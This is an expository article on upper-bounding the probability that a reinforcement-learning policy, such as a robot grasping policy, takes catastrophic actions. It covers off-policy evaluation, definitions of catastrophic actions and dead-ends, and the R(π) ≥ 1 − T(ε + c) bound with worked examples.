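# Upper-bounding the probability that a learned policy takes catastrophic actions

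## Episodes, policies and logged data

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward that measures how well the attempt went, and changes its behaviour so that the reward tends to rise. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers have trained policies to play video games and steer robot arms, and some hope to use them to choose treatments for patients.

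A policy can recover from some mistakes but not others. In a task that ends in success or failure, an action is catastrophic if no later behaviour can bring success. The problem is how to put an upper limit on the probability that a particular policy takes such an action.

The obvious method is to run the policy many times and count the catastrophic actions. That takes hardware and time, and some mistakes could break something or hurt someone. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) describe a robot policy that, when told to grab a red block quickly, touched a person's hand on the way in a video simulation. They regard hardware tests of this kind of safety as often infeasible. So an engineer often has reason not to run a new policy, but does have records from running other policies.

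### A robot that lifts objects out of a bin

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained robot arms to pick up objects, a task that illustrates the basic terms. At each step the policy receives a *state*, which consists of a 472-by-472-pixel image from a camera over the robot's shoulder, the gripper's height, and whether the gripper is open. The policy then selects an *action*, which can move the gripper in three dimensions, rotate it, open or close it, or end the attempt. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. It lasts at most 20 steps, and this maximum is the *horizon*, T.

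The reward is 1 if the gripper holds an object above a certain height at the end, and 0 otherwise. (During training, the researchers also subtracted 0.05 for each step before the end to encourage quick grasps.) The *return* is the total reward of an episode. With a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end, the expected return of a policy π, written R(π), is its probability of success, and 1 − R(π) is its probability of failure. Ending the attempt with an empty gripper counts as a catastrophic action in this task, even though it harms no one.

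All of this assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. A camera image may not, since one object can hide another. Kalashnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a framework that allows for hidden information would be more general, but they assume that the current observation is enough.

Their robot chooses actions with a *Q-function*, a learned score Q(s, a) that predicts the eventual return from taking action a in state s. A score of 0.8 for closing the gripper now would mean a predicted 80% chance of success. Training pushes each score towards the reward just received plus the best score available in the next state. The policy takes the action with the highest score, the "argmax" of Q. Because gripper movements vary continuously, the robot cannot compare them all. Instead, it samples 64 candidates, fits a bell curve to the best six, and samples a final 64 from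 that curve.

The probability of failure cannot be read reliably from these scores, because training can produce scores that are badly wrong as forecasts even when the policy is good. For example, applying the same increasing function to every score changes the forecasts but not which action scores highest. Scores that are too high by mistake are more worrying. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action will tend to choose actions with overestimated scores, particularly actions that the training data rarely contained.

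A policy that produces logged data is called a *behaviour policy*, and Kalashnikov and colleagues used several. They began collecting data with a partly random script that succeeded in about 15 to 30% of its attempts, and switched to the learned policy once it reached 50%. Over four months and some 800 robot hours, they gathered more than 580,000 attempts. A policy trained only on these data lifted 87% of test objects. Training then continued while the newest policy made another 28,000 attempts, and its success rate rose to 96%. The researchers suggest that the extra attempts let the policy correct its own over-optimistic guesses, which it cannot do from old records alone.

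### Reweighting the old episodes

*Off-policy evaluation* means trying to judge a policy from data that other policies produced. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, treats this kind of problem as the question of what would have happened if a robot had acted differently.

Importance sampling, the first standard tool, answers by counting some logged episodes more heavily than others. Suppose that in a certain state the behaviour policy closed the gripper 20% of the time and the new policy would do so 60% of the time. An episode in which the gripper closed there should count three times. Over a whole episode the ratios multiply. With π for the new policy and π_b for the behaviour policy, the weight is

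weight = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ), with t running from 1 to T,

and the estimate of R(π) is the average, over all logged episodes, of weight times return. On average this gives the right answer, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take. That proviso is the *coverage* condition.

An estimate that is right on average can be far off on any one dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) considers a task with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy flips a fair coin at each step and the new policy always takes a fixed action. If the task lasts 20 steps, a logged episode matches the new policy throughout with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, and every other episode gets a weight of zero. With 4,000 logged episodes, the chance of even one match is about 1 in 260. Without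 a match, the estimated probability of success is 0. The estimated probability of failure, if computed the same way, is also 0, which is the more dangerous error when the aim is an upper limit on failure. If one episode matches and succeeds, the estimate of R(π) is about 262, even though R(π) cannot exceed 1.

Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. If the ratio at a single step can be as large as w, their error bound for returns between 0 and 1 grows like √(wᵀ/n), where n is the number of episodes. The growth is harmless when w is very close to 1, meaning that the new policy hardly differs from the old one. Importance sampling fails on this toy task even though 4,000 episodes contain about 40,000 examples of each action, which should be plenty. It fails because it does not use the fact that all those episodes pass through the same state.

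*Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists several refinements. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within range and usually reduces its variance, but adds some bias. Another variant drops the ratios for steps after a reward has arrived, but in the grasping task the only reward arrives at the end, so no ratios are dropped. The "doubly robust" estimator starts from a learned Q-function and uses the weights only to correct its errors. It is unbiased if either the behaviour policy is known or the learned model is correct. Jiang and Xie note that these refinements do not remove the broad dependence on the horizon.

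### Unknown behaviour policies and single-valued choices

The grasping robot adds two further difficulties. First, the ratio needs π_b, and mixed data gathered over months may not include a usable record of how likely each action was. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual solution, which is to estimate π_b from the data. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) reports that an estimated π_b can even give a lower mean squared error than the true one. However, the supporting theory requires the right family of candidate policies for π_b, and that family is hard to choose when the state is a photograph and the data come from a script and a succession of half-trained networks.

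The other difficulty is that an argmax policy is deterministic, because it puts all its probability on one action. With a short list of actions, the ratio still exists, though it is usually zero. With continuous actions, it does not exist, because the logged action has zero probability of exactly matching the new policy's choice. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (Kallus and Uehara, 2020) addresses this with a kernel, a smooth window that weights logged actions by how close they are to the policy's choice. Widening the window uses more of the data but includes more actions that the policy would not choose.

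The amount of data needed depends on how the smoothing works. If the estimator multiplies windows along the whole episode, its mean squared error shrinks only like n^(−4/(T+4)), so at 20 steps it takes 64 times as many episodes to halve the error. Kallus and Uehara's better estimators compare how often each policy reaches a state instead of multiplying ratios step by step, and their error shrinks like n^(−4/5) regardless of the horizon. Both rates assume that the behaviour policy covers the neighbourhood of the chosen action and that actions have a single dimension, whereas a gripper command has several. Lee, Guntara and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*, learned the shape of the window from data and got better accuracy than earlier methods in their tests. The objection that importance sampling is undefined for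 deterministic policies is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, but the remedies still require smoothness and coverage.

### Running the policy in a learned world

The second standard tool is a learned model of the environment, a network trained on the logged data to predict the next state from the current state and action. The evaluator runs the new policy in this model and counts the simulated successes. This requires neither the behaviour policy's probabilities nor a density ratio, but the estimate depends entirely on the model's predictions. With camera images, the model has to predict many images in a row, each based on the previous prediction.

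This was a strong reason to look elsewhere in 2019, but it is weaker now. Choromanski and colleagues fine-tuned Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 on robot data and ran eight policies inside it, on five tasks for a two-armed robot. They checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the policies well but underestimated their success rates. Episodes lasted eight seconds, and people scored the videos. The model still had trouble simulating contact with small objects. In one clip, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. *ProWorld* (2026), which predicts the robot's joint and gripper state along with the video, reached a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real success rates, over three policies and four tasks.

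For an upper bound on failure, the direction of a model's error matters more than the correlation. Veo underestimated success, which is the safe direction, but another model could overestimate it. *ProWorld* points out that a model that fails to reproduce the outcomes of failed actions will make the policy look better than it is. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds that a policy trained inside such a model may learn to exploit its flaws. Another survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), notes that predicted and real success rates do not always match, and describes the method as useful mainly for comparing policies.

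### A theorem, a confidence bound and a ranking

Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, wanted a method for cases where both tools fail, with camera images as input, an unknown behaviour policy and a deterministic policy to judge. They wanted it because, as Irpan (2019) pointed out in a company post, *Off-Policy Classification*, a team can train any number of policies on old data without using a robot, but needs the robot to find out which of them are any good. Their hardest test used 15 grasping policies with real success rates from 17% to 91%, and 4,000 logged real episodes, 40% of them successful.

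"Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification" treats the Q-function as a classifier that should score actions that leave success possible higher than catastrophic ones. The paper derives both a theorem and a score from this idea, and readers can easily mistake the theorem for proof that the score is accurate.

Let ε be the probability that the policy takes a catastrophic action at a step, given that it has made no earlier mistake and success is still possible, averaged over the steps. Let c be the largest probability that chance alone ruins a position after a sound action. Irpan and colleagues prove that R(π), the probability of success in a task of T steps, satisfies R(π) ≥ 1 − T(ε + c). If ε were 0.001 and c zero, a 20-step grasping policy would fail at most 2% of the time. The inequality holds for every task of this kind without any data, but it does not determine ε. Since ε is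 not observed, calculating a number for the risk requires a value for it from another source.

A confidence bound is a limit computed from data by a procedure guaranteed to give a correct limit for, say, 95% of the datasets that could have been collected. In the simplest case, the data are direct trials of the policy. Kalashnikov and colleagues had seven robots make 102 test attempts each, 714 in all, and 96% succeeded. If those attempts can be treated as independent, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result on averages, which Jiang and Xie use as their starting point) puts the true success rate within √(ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 714)), about five percentage points, of the observed one. With 95% confidence, the policy fails no more than about 9% of the time on objects like those tested.

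High-confidence off-policy evaluation seeks such a guarantee from other policies' data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) defines it as finding a lower bound on a policy's value that is correct with a preset level of confidence. Strict methods apply Hoeffding-type inequalities to the importance weights, whose enormous range makes the bounds loose. Less strict methods resample the data or assume normally distributed errors, which gives tighter bounds, but their stated confidence is only approximate.

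Irpan and colleagues observe that a ranking score, used only to choose among policies, need only *correlate* with return. Suppose a score assigns 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to three policies whose real success rates are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The correlation is perfect, although every score is wrong as an estimate of the success rate. If the real rates were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation would still be perfect, but the best policy would fail in 70% of its attempts. Such a score is useful to an engineer who has a thousand policies and can test only ten a day, but it gives almost no information about whether the best one is safe to deploy.

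Irpan and colleagues prove a theorem about ε and test their scores by how well the scores rank policies. They do not compute a confidence bound on ε.

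## What makes an action catastrophic

A limit on ε, the per-step error, means little until we define which actions are catastrophic. Irpan and colleagues define them for tasks whose only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the final step. Their Definition 1 refers to an optimal policy, π*, which has the best possible chance of success from every state.

- A pair of a state and an action is *feasible* if π* has a non-zero probability of success after that action in that state.
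- The pair is *catastrophic* if even π* has zero probability of success.
- A state is feasible if it has at least one feasible action, and catastrophic if all its actions are catastrophic.

Q*(s, a) is the probability of success when the policy takes action a in state s and π* makes every later choice. The pair (s, a) is catastrophic exactly when Q*(s, a) = 0. The task determines the values of Q*, which may differ from the predictions of a robot's learned Q-function.

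Whether an action is catastrophic does not depend on the policy being evaluated. Suppose a gripper hovers over a block, and a clumsy policy always knocks the block away when it gets close. Lowering the gripper is still feasible, because a better policy could finish the grasp from there. An engineer comparing a thousand policies can therefore use one set of labels for all of them. If the labels depended on what each policy would do next, every policy would need its own set, and the engineer would have to know how well each one performs before labeling anything.

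### What the outcome of an episode reveals

Every action in a successful episode was feasible, because a catastrophic action would have made success impossible from that point on. This holds whether a person, a crude script or a partly trained network chose the actions. It also holds if the success was lucky, since even a lucky success shows that success was possible.

Failure is less informative than success. Irpan and colleagues point out that an episode can fail through bad luck after sound actions. Even when chance plays no part and the episode began in a feasible state, failure shows only that one of the policy's actions made success impossible. The last action must be catastrophic, because it was certain to lead to failure, but success may have become impossible much earlier.

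*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) gives an example in which a chain of states runs from s₁ to sₙ, and only sₙ is unsafe. Each state offers two actions, and both lead to the next state. An observer sees the accident on the move into sₙ, but the mistake was the action that led into s₁.

### A tree with three choices

Suppose a policy starts at the root of a tree and turns left or right three times, ending at one of eight leaves. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 states where the policy might have to choose, each with two actions, so there are 14 state-action pairs.

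If left-left-left is the only successful ending, the 3 pairs on the path to it are feasible and the other 11 are catastrophic. Three of those 11 are wrong turns off the path, and the other 8 are both actions in each of the four states where success is already out of reach. Only the wrong turns contribute to ε, because ε covers only feasible states with no earlier mistake.

If left-right-left is instead the only *failed* ending, 13 pairs are feasible and 1 is catastrophic, namely the final left turn into the failure leaf.

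An episode that goes left, right, left fails in both trees and leaves the same record. The mistake was the second turn in the tree with one success and the third turn in the tree with one failure. A logged success for left-left-left would show that the first turn was sound, but it can occur in either tree. Only a logged success for left-right-right would show that the second turn was also sound, and that success is possible only in the tree with one failure.

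Irpan and colleagues tested their scores on a deeper tree of this kind, with one successful leaf. They started each episode at a state chosen uniformly at random from those above the leaves, so some episodes could not succeed whatever the policy did. The record of such an episode contains a failure but no avoidable mistake.

### Very small chances of success

Under this definition, an action is feasible whether it leaves a one-in-a-million chance of success or makes success almost certain.

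In a further experiment, Irpan and colleagues made their tree noisy, so that with a fixed probability the environment carried out a random action instead of the policy's choice. If the three-choice tree with one successful leaf has the lowest noise level in their results, 0.4, and the random action is equally likely to be left or right, a policy that chooses the wrong turn goes the right way 20% of the time. Every wrong turn off the successful path therefore becomes feasible. The number of feasible pairs rises from 3 to 6, and the 8 remaining catastrophic pairs are all in states where success is already impossible.

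As a result, no policy can make a fatal mistake in a feasible state, and ε is zero for all of them. A policy that always aims for the successful leaf reaches it with probability 0.8³, or about 51%, while one that always aims the wrong way reaches it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Neither ε nor the transition risk c reflects this difference. The transition risk is the largest probability that chance turns a feasible pair into a hopeless next state. It is 0.8 for both policies here because it is a maximum over all pairs in the task, including those that a good policy would avoid.

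The definition therefore works best where outcomes depend little on chance. In his company post, Irpan assumes that they don't depend on it at all, and calls feasible actions "effective". Q* is then always 0 or 1, and an action is feasible if a good enough policy is certain to succeed after it.

The definition is insensitive to risk because it calls an action catastrophic only when Q* is exactly zero. But this cutoff also makes success a reliable label, since a successful episode proves that its actions were feasible. If the cutoff were raised to, say, 1% to account for risk, a success would no longer prove this, because it could be one of the rare successes after a bad action.

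### Dropped objects and time limits

In the grasping task, whether dropping an object is catastrophic depends on when it happens. Opening the gripper at step 3 and letting a block fall back into the bin is usually feasible, because the robot has time to pick it up again. Opening it at step 20, the last step allowed, is catastrophic, even if nobody is hurt and the block is undamaged. Conversely, the simulated robot that touched a person's hand on its way to a red block did nothing catastrophic by this standard if it could still grasp the block.

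The time limit affects the labels in another way. Suppose that lowering the gripper, closing it and lifting an object each take at least one step. If the gripper is empty and above the bin with only two steps left, every action is catastrophic. With exactly three steps left, moving sideways is catastrophic because it leaves too little time to lift an object, although the same move at step 2 would do almost no harm.

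Each state-action pair has a single label only if the state includes the number of steps left. The grasping robot's state did not include this number, so two identical pairs could have opposite labels if one occurred early and the other late. Time limits also make logged data harder to label, since an episode may fail only because it was cut off.

### Coding the absence of harm as success

Definition 1 does not specify what counts as success, so it can serve as a definition of safety. If the designer gives a reward of 1 when no harm has occurred by the end of the episode and 0 otherwise, an action is catastrophic exactly when it makes harm before the end unavoidable.

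*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same coding in reverse. It assigns a cost of 1 to a safety violation and 0 to everything else, and the episode ends at the first violation. Without discounting, the expected total cost is the probability of a violation.

Their example is a car that must brake to avoid hitting an obstacle. To put numbers on it, suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The driver chooses between braking and coasting every half second. At 40 metres from the obstacle, coasting is feasible, because the car will be 30 metres away at the next choice and can still stop. At 30 metres, coasting is catastrophic, because the car will be 20 metres away at the next choice and even full braking will not prevent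 a collision.

This coding still has the problem with small chances, which is more serious for safety. An action with a 99% chance of injuring someone is feasible, because the injury might not happen. A policy could injure people often and still have an ε of zero, with all the danger counted under c. Harm that appears after the last step does not count either. A robot that never moves may also score perfectly. The designer can prevent that by rewarding only a successful grasp without harm, but then ending with an empty gripper is catastrophic again, so ε combines injuries with missed blocks.

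### Dead-end states

Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the label to states. They call a final state undesired if it prevents the maximum return. A dead-end is a state from which every possible course is certain to reach an undesired final state in a finite number of steps. In the example above, the car is in a dead-end at 20 metres. They assume that the environment signals when the policy enters an undesired final state, but not when it enters a dead-end, which may happen much earlier.

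In a task that ends in either success or failure, a dead-end is the same as a catastrophic state in Definition 1. Later work differs in how it handles the cases in between. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. The negative of the best achievable value after a treatment is then the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve. This probability is 1 for a catastrophic treatment and only slightly lower, 0.999999, for one that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of survival.

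They also define *rescue* states, from which some course of treatment makes recovery certain. Definition 1 has no equivalent, since a feasible state only has to leave some chance of success. Much of the risk in medicine lies in states where recovery is possible but not certain.

Calculating these probabilities directly requires knowing every dead-end, every bad final state and the probability of every transition. Fatemi and colleagues consider this nearly impossible, so they estimate the values from records instead. The hospital then has to record only what happened to each patient and who died. In their data, 1,881 of the 19,611 patients died. The estimates can be wrong, however. In a small grid world that they built to illustrate the method, values from incomplete training failed to identify some of the true dead-ends. In a hospital, if doctors never tried a treatment, their records cannot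 show directly that it would have saved a patient who seemed beyond help.

### Actions that someone has designated

Shperberg and colleagues use a labelling function that assigns every state-action pair a 1 for safe or a 0 for unsafe, and the pairs labelled 0 are catastrophic. They aim to build a *shield*, a filter that stops a program from repeating a known mistake. Their example is a self-driving car that hits the car in front.

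Because this definition does not refer to reward or an optimal policy, it avoids the odd cases above. A designer can leave dropped blocks off the list and include an action that injures someone 1% of the time. But someone has to know the right label for every pair that matters. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the program receives the label as soon as it acts, which they call a strong assumption.

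They give two reasons to think it could hold. With a simulator, one could run an accident backwards to find the action after which it became unavoidable. If accidents are rare enough, experts could investigate each one, as they already do for aircraft and self-driving cars. The simulator method uses the same idea as Definition 1, since it looks for the point after which nothing could have prevented the accident. The freedom to choose the labels is therefore most useful when the designers have some other standard and can apply it reliably.

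### A signal that failure has happened

The least demanding approach is to detect failure when it occurs. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a signal that is 0 while the robot is "alive" and 1 when it reaches a failure state, which ends the episode. For a walking robot, a sensor that detects a fall might be enough. Nobody has to know in advance which states are dangerous, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that a robot that learns only from its own experience must then fail a few times.

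The signal marks a state but does not identify which action was at fault. In the braking example, it arrives when the car hits the obstacle, more than a second after the decision to coast made the crash unavoidable. Measuring the danger of earlier states requires specifying how the policy would act from each of them. Bharadhwaj and colleagues estimate the probability that the current policy will fail, so their measure of danger changes as the policy learns. This is useful for limiting a policy's risk during training, but it does not provide a single set of labels for comparing many policies.

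Zhang and colleagues judge each state by the safest policy they can learn, which brings the boundary close to that of Definition 1. They object to using the current policy, and compare doing so to a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. In the braking example, a policy that brakes only half as hard needs 50 metres to stop, so it would make a position 40 metres away look unsafe. Their proof that judging by the safest policy identifies dead-ends assumes that chance plays no part and that every dead-end leads to failure within a fixed number of steps.

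### Tasks with more than two outcomes

Many tasks have outcomes between complete success and complete failure. In an appendix, Irpan and colleagues sketch how to extend their method to such tasks by splitting each one into several binary tasks.

They begin by moving all the reward to the end of the episode. The state carries a running total, and the policy receives that total at the final step. Every policy keeps the same expected return. They then assume that only a finite number of returns are possible, c₁ < c₂ < … < cₙ, and use a standard identity for the expected return:

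expected return = c₁ + Σᵢ (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) · P(return ≥ cᵢ), with i running from 2 to n.

Each probability in the sum is the success rate in a new binary task, where an episode succeeds if its return is at least cᵢ. Suppose a task can end with 0, 1 or 3 points, and a policy gets at least 1 point 90% of the time and 3 points 50% of the time. Its expected return is 0 + 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.9.

An action can be catastrophic at one threshold and feasible at another. A move that rules out 3 points but leaves 1 point within reach is catastrophic only in the task that requires 3. For safety, thresholds may be more useful than the expected return, because a designer could rank outcomes by severity and look only at the threshold that separates tolerable outcomes from the worst ones.

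Irpan and colleagues offer this as a "template" for a possible extension and report no experiments with it. Irpan's post also leaves partial credit to future work. The identity requires probabilities, but the template uses the OPC score in their place, and Irpan and colleagues say that score does not directly estimate a policy's return.

A second difficulty is that a single Q-function has to work for every threshold. Suppose one action always earns 1 point, while another earns 3 points half the time and nothing otherwise. A correct Q-function assigns them values of 1 and 1.5, so it ranks the second action higher. But if the task is to earn at least 1 point, the first action is better, because it always succeeds while the second succeeds only half the time.

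Irpan and colleagues also assume that every possible return appears in the logged data. If the worst outcome does not appear in the log, the procedure creates no threshold to separate it from the outcomes that do.

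## From errors per step to the chance of a failed episode

In a task with a single reward for success, a policy can fail by taking a catastrophic action or through bad luck. Theorem 1 of Irpan and colleagues, stated earlier, adds up these two risks over the T steps of an episode to bound R(π), the probability of success:

R(π) ≥ 1 − T(ε + c).

An episode survives to step t if every action the policy has taken so far was feasible and the current state is still feasible. Among these surviving episodes, εₜ is the probability that the policy's next action is catastrophic. The per-step error ε is the average of ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_T. If the policy always takes the highest-scoring action, εₜ is the share of surviving episodes in which that action is catastrophic.

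Counting only surviving episodes can lower the later εₜ. Suppose half the bins hold a slippery block that the policy always loses for good on its first move, and the other half hold blocks that it handles perfectly. Then ε₁ is 0.5 and every later εₜ is 0, because only the easy bins remain, even though the policy might handle a slippery block just as badly at step 5.

The transition risk c is again the largest probability that chance turns a feasible pair into a hopeless state. So c is a worst case over the whole task, while ε is an average over the situations the policy reaches.

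### Adding up the first things to go wrong

We assume that the episode starts in a feasible state, and we count a failed final outcome as a hopeless state. An episode then succeeds exactly when the policy chooses a feasible action at every step and chance never leads from a feasible action to a hopeless state. Every failed episode therefore has exactly one step at which success first becomes impossible, so the probability of failure is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that success first becomes impossible at that step.

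Let pₜ be the probability that success is still possible when step t begins. From there, the policy takes a catastrophic action with probability εₜ. Otherwise it takes a feasible action, and chance ruins the episode with probability at most c. The risk at this step is therefore at most εₜ + c, and

1 − R(π) ≤ Σₜ pₜ(εₜ + c) ≤ Σₜ (εₜ + c) = T(ε + c), with t running from 1 to T.

The second inequality holds because no pₜ exceeds 1, and the final equality holds because the εₜ sum to Tε. Rearranging gives the theorem. The proof does not depend on how the policy was trained.

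The same reasoning gives an exact formula, which Irpan and colleagues do not state. Let cₜ be the probability that chance ruins a surviving episode at step t after the policy has taken a feasible action. An episode survives the step with probability (1 − εₜ)(1 − cₜ), so R(π) is the product of these terms over all T steps. If the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that chance plays no part after the start, every cₜ is zero and

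1 − R(π) = 1 − ∏ₜ (1 − εₜ).

### Failed episodes and catastrophic actions

The theorem limits the probability of failure, whereas the original question was about catastrophic actions. Definition 1 connects the two. A catastrophic action rules out success, so every episode that contains one fails:

P(π ever takes a catastrophic action) ≤ 1 − R(π) ≤ T(ε + c).

Irpan and colleagues prove the right-hand inequality, and the left-hand one follows from their definition. Any upper limit on the failure rate, including one from trial runs, is therefore an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophic action.

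The left-hand probability includes some catastrophic actions that the policy could not have avoided. If the robot ends up in a hopeless state at step 8 by chance, any action it takes at step 9 is catastrophic by definition. An episode can fail without a catastrophic action only when the last action has a bad outcome by chance.

The probability that the policy itself makes success impossible from a feasible state counts only avoidable mistakes. It equals Σₜ pₜεₜ, which is at most Tε, with no term for transition risk. This bound also follows from the proof, although the paper does not state it. It can be useful in a task with a lot of chance, but a low value does not mean that the policy performs well. In the noisy tree described earlier, a policy that always aimed the wrong way made no avoidable mistakes and still failed more than 99% of the time.

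### Numbers for a 20-step task

With deterministic dynamics and the same error at every step, the bound and the exact formula give these failure probabilities for T = 20:

| Error at every step | Upper bound, Tε | Exact probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0198 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.64 |

The bound is nearly exact for small errors and vacuous at 0.05, since no probability can exceed 1. It becomes loose because it counts later mistakes even in episodes that have already failed. Episodes with more than one mistake are rare when the total error is small.

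If the errors vary between steps, the average ε does not fix the probability of failure, but it does confine it to a range. With deterministic dynamics, the standard inequality 1 − x ≤ e⁻ˣ gives

1 − e^(−Tε) ≤ 1 − R(π) ≤ Tε.

If the average error over 20 steps is 0.001, the failure rate must be between 0.0198 and 0.02. If the average is 0.05, the failure rate can be anywhere from 0.63 to 1. Irpan and colleagues point out that it reaches the upper bound when all the error falls on the last step. For example, a policy that makes no mistakes for 19 steps and always makes one on the 20th has an average error of 0.05 and fails every time. The upper bound is also exact when all the error falls on any other single step.

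To guarantee a success rate of 90% over 20 steps, ε + c must be at most 0.1/20 = 0.005. For 99%, it must be at most 0.0005. These requirements are strict, but not mainly because the theorem is loose. With deterministic dynamics and equal errors, even the exact formula allows an error of only 0.00525 for 90% success.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on ε + c when the failure rate is known. The grasping robot of Kalashnikov and colleagues failed in about 4% of its test attempts. If that was its true failure rate and every attempt could have succeeded, then ε + c was at least 0.04/20 = 0.002. An estimate of ε well below 0.002 would be wrong unless chance accounted for the difference.

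### Why the bound grows with T and not T²

Irpan and colleagues give a second proof for deterministic tasks, adapting a result from imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that mistakes can compound, and their bound grows with the square of the horizon T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result for tasks whose cost at each step is between 0 and 1. If ε is the policy's average probability of departing from the expert's choice in states that the expert visits, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

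An informal argument from Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, shows where the two factors of T come from. Suppose that after a mistake the policy is lost for the rest of the episode. A mistake at step t can then cost as much as T − t + 1, so the expected extra cost is at most about

Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε.

If the only reward comes at the end, a mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1, no matter when it happens. Every weight in the sum therefore becomes 1, and the total is Tε.

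A three-state task in Sokolov's *Behavioral Cloning* (2018) shows the worst case. The expert moves from the starting state to a second state and stays there for the rest of the T-step episode. The learned policy makes the wrong first move with probability Tε. This takes it to a third state that the expert never visits, where it keeps choosing wrongly until the episode ends. The expert spends one step in T in the starting state, so the policy's average error on the expert's states is ε. With T = 20 and ε = 0.001, the policy fails in 2% of episodes and incurs a cost of 1 on each of the 20 steps when it does. Its expected cost is 0.4, or T²ε. If a failed episode instead incurs a single cost of 1 at the end, the expected cost is 0.02, or Tε.

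The policy behaves the same way under both costs and goes wrong equally often. Much of the difference between the two bounds is therefore a matter of scale, since 0.4 out of a possible 20 and 0.02 out of a possible 1 are both 2%. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) states the standard bound with this scale as a separate factor: up to a constant, the loss is at most the range of the total reward times the horizon times the per-step error. The range is T when each step can earn up to 1, and 1 when there is a single reward at the end.

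The remaining factor of T means that longer tasks fail more often if the error at each step stays the same. But Tε is the sum of the errors over the episode, and training might keep that sum small even when the task is long. Foster and colleagues prove that a policy can learn to copy an expert on a long task with no more demonstrations than on a short one. They assume that the range of the total reward stays fixed, that the set of candidate policies includes the expert, and that this set's complexity does not grow with the length of the episode. The policy must also train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to the expert's actions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot, the gap between the learned policy and the expert did not depend on the length of the episode.

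The two literatures also define errors differently. In ordinary imitation learning, it is an error for the learner to approach a block from the right when the expert approaches from the left, even if both succeed. The ε of Theorem 1 counts only catastrophic actions. Irpan and colleagues connect the two definitions by observing that in a deterministic task, any policy that takes only feasible actions always succeeds and so can serve as an expert.

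They also treat the states in surviving episodes as the states an expert would visit, which is not always correct. In the example with slippery blocks, an expert would still be holding a slippery block at step 5, but none of the policy's surviving episodes would contain one. The bound holds with either set of states, because the policy's first mistake always happens in a state an expert could have reached by making the same earlier choices. But measuring errors on the expert's states can give a larger ε, because it also counts mistakes the policy would never make because it would already have failed.

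### Hopeless starts, missing deadlines and the final outcome

Suppose 10% of bins arrive empty. A policy that handles every other bin perfectly has ε = 0, and c can also be 0, because neither quantity covers states that were hopeless from the start. The theorem would then promise certain success, but the policy succeeds only 90% of the time. The repair is to add the probability of a hopeless start, h:

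1 − R(π) ≤ h + T(ε + c).

This term can be large. The deeper tree with random starting states, on which Irpan and colleagues tested their scores, has 63 states above the leaves. Only 6 of them lie on the path to success, so even a perfect policy succeeds in less than 10% of episodes. In an appendix, Irpan and colleagues suggest considering only the starting states from which the policy's actions can affect the outcome. That makes sense for comparing policies, but an estimate of how often the robot will fail has to include the starting states from which it cannot succeed.

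The theorem also needs a deadline. Without one, a robot could hover over the bin forever and never pick anything up. Success would remain possible at every moment, so none of its actions would be catastrophic, and both ε and c could be zero. A deadline rules this out because hovering eventually becomes catastrophic. The deadline also matters for a policy that does try, because a constant error of 0.001 per step makes the bound vacuous after 1,000 steps. With deterministic dynamics, the true probability of having made a fatal mistake by then is 63%, and it approaches 1 as the episode continues.

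The theorem holds only if a failed final outcome counts as a catastrophic state, which is easy to overlook. Irpan and colleagues define a catastrophic state by the actions available in it, but no actions remain after the last step. Consider a task with one step and one action, which succeeds on the toss of a fair coin. The action is feasible, so ε is 0. If c covered only moves to states where the policy still had to act, it would also be 0, and the theorem would guarantee success in a task that fails half the time. Counting the failed outcome as catastrophic makes c equal to 0.5, and the bound of 50% is then exact.

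### When chance plays a large part

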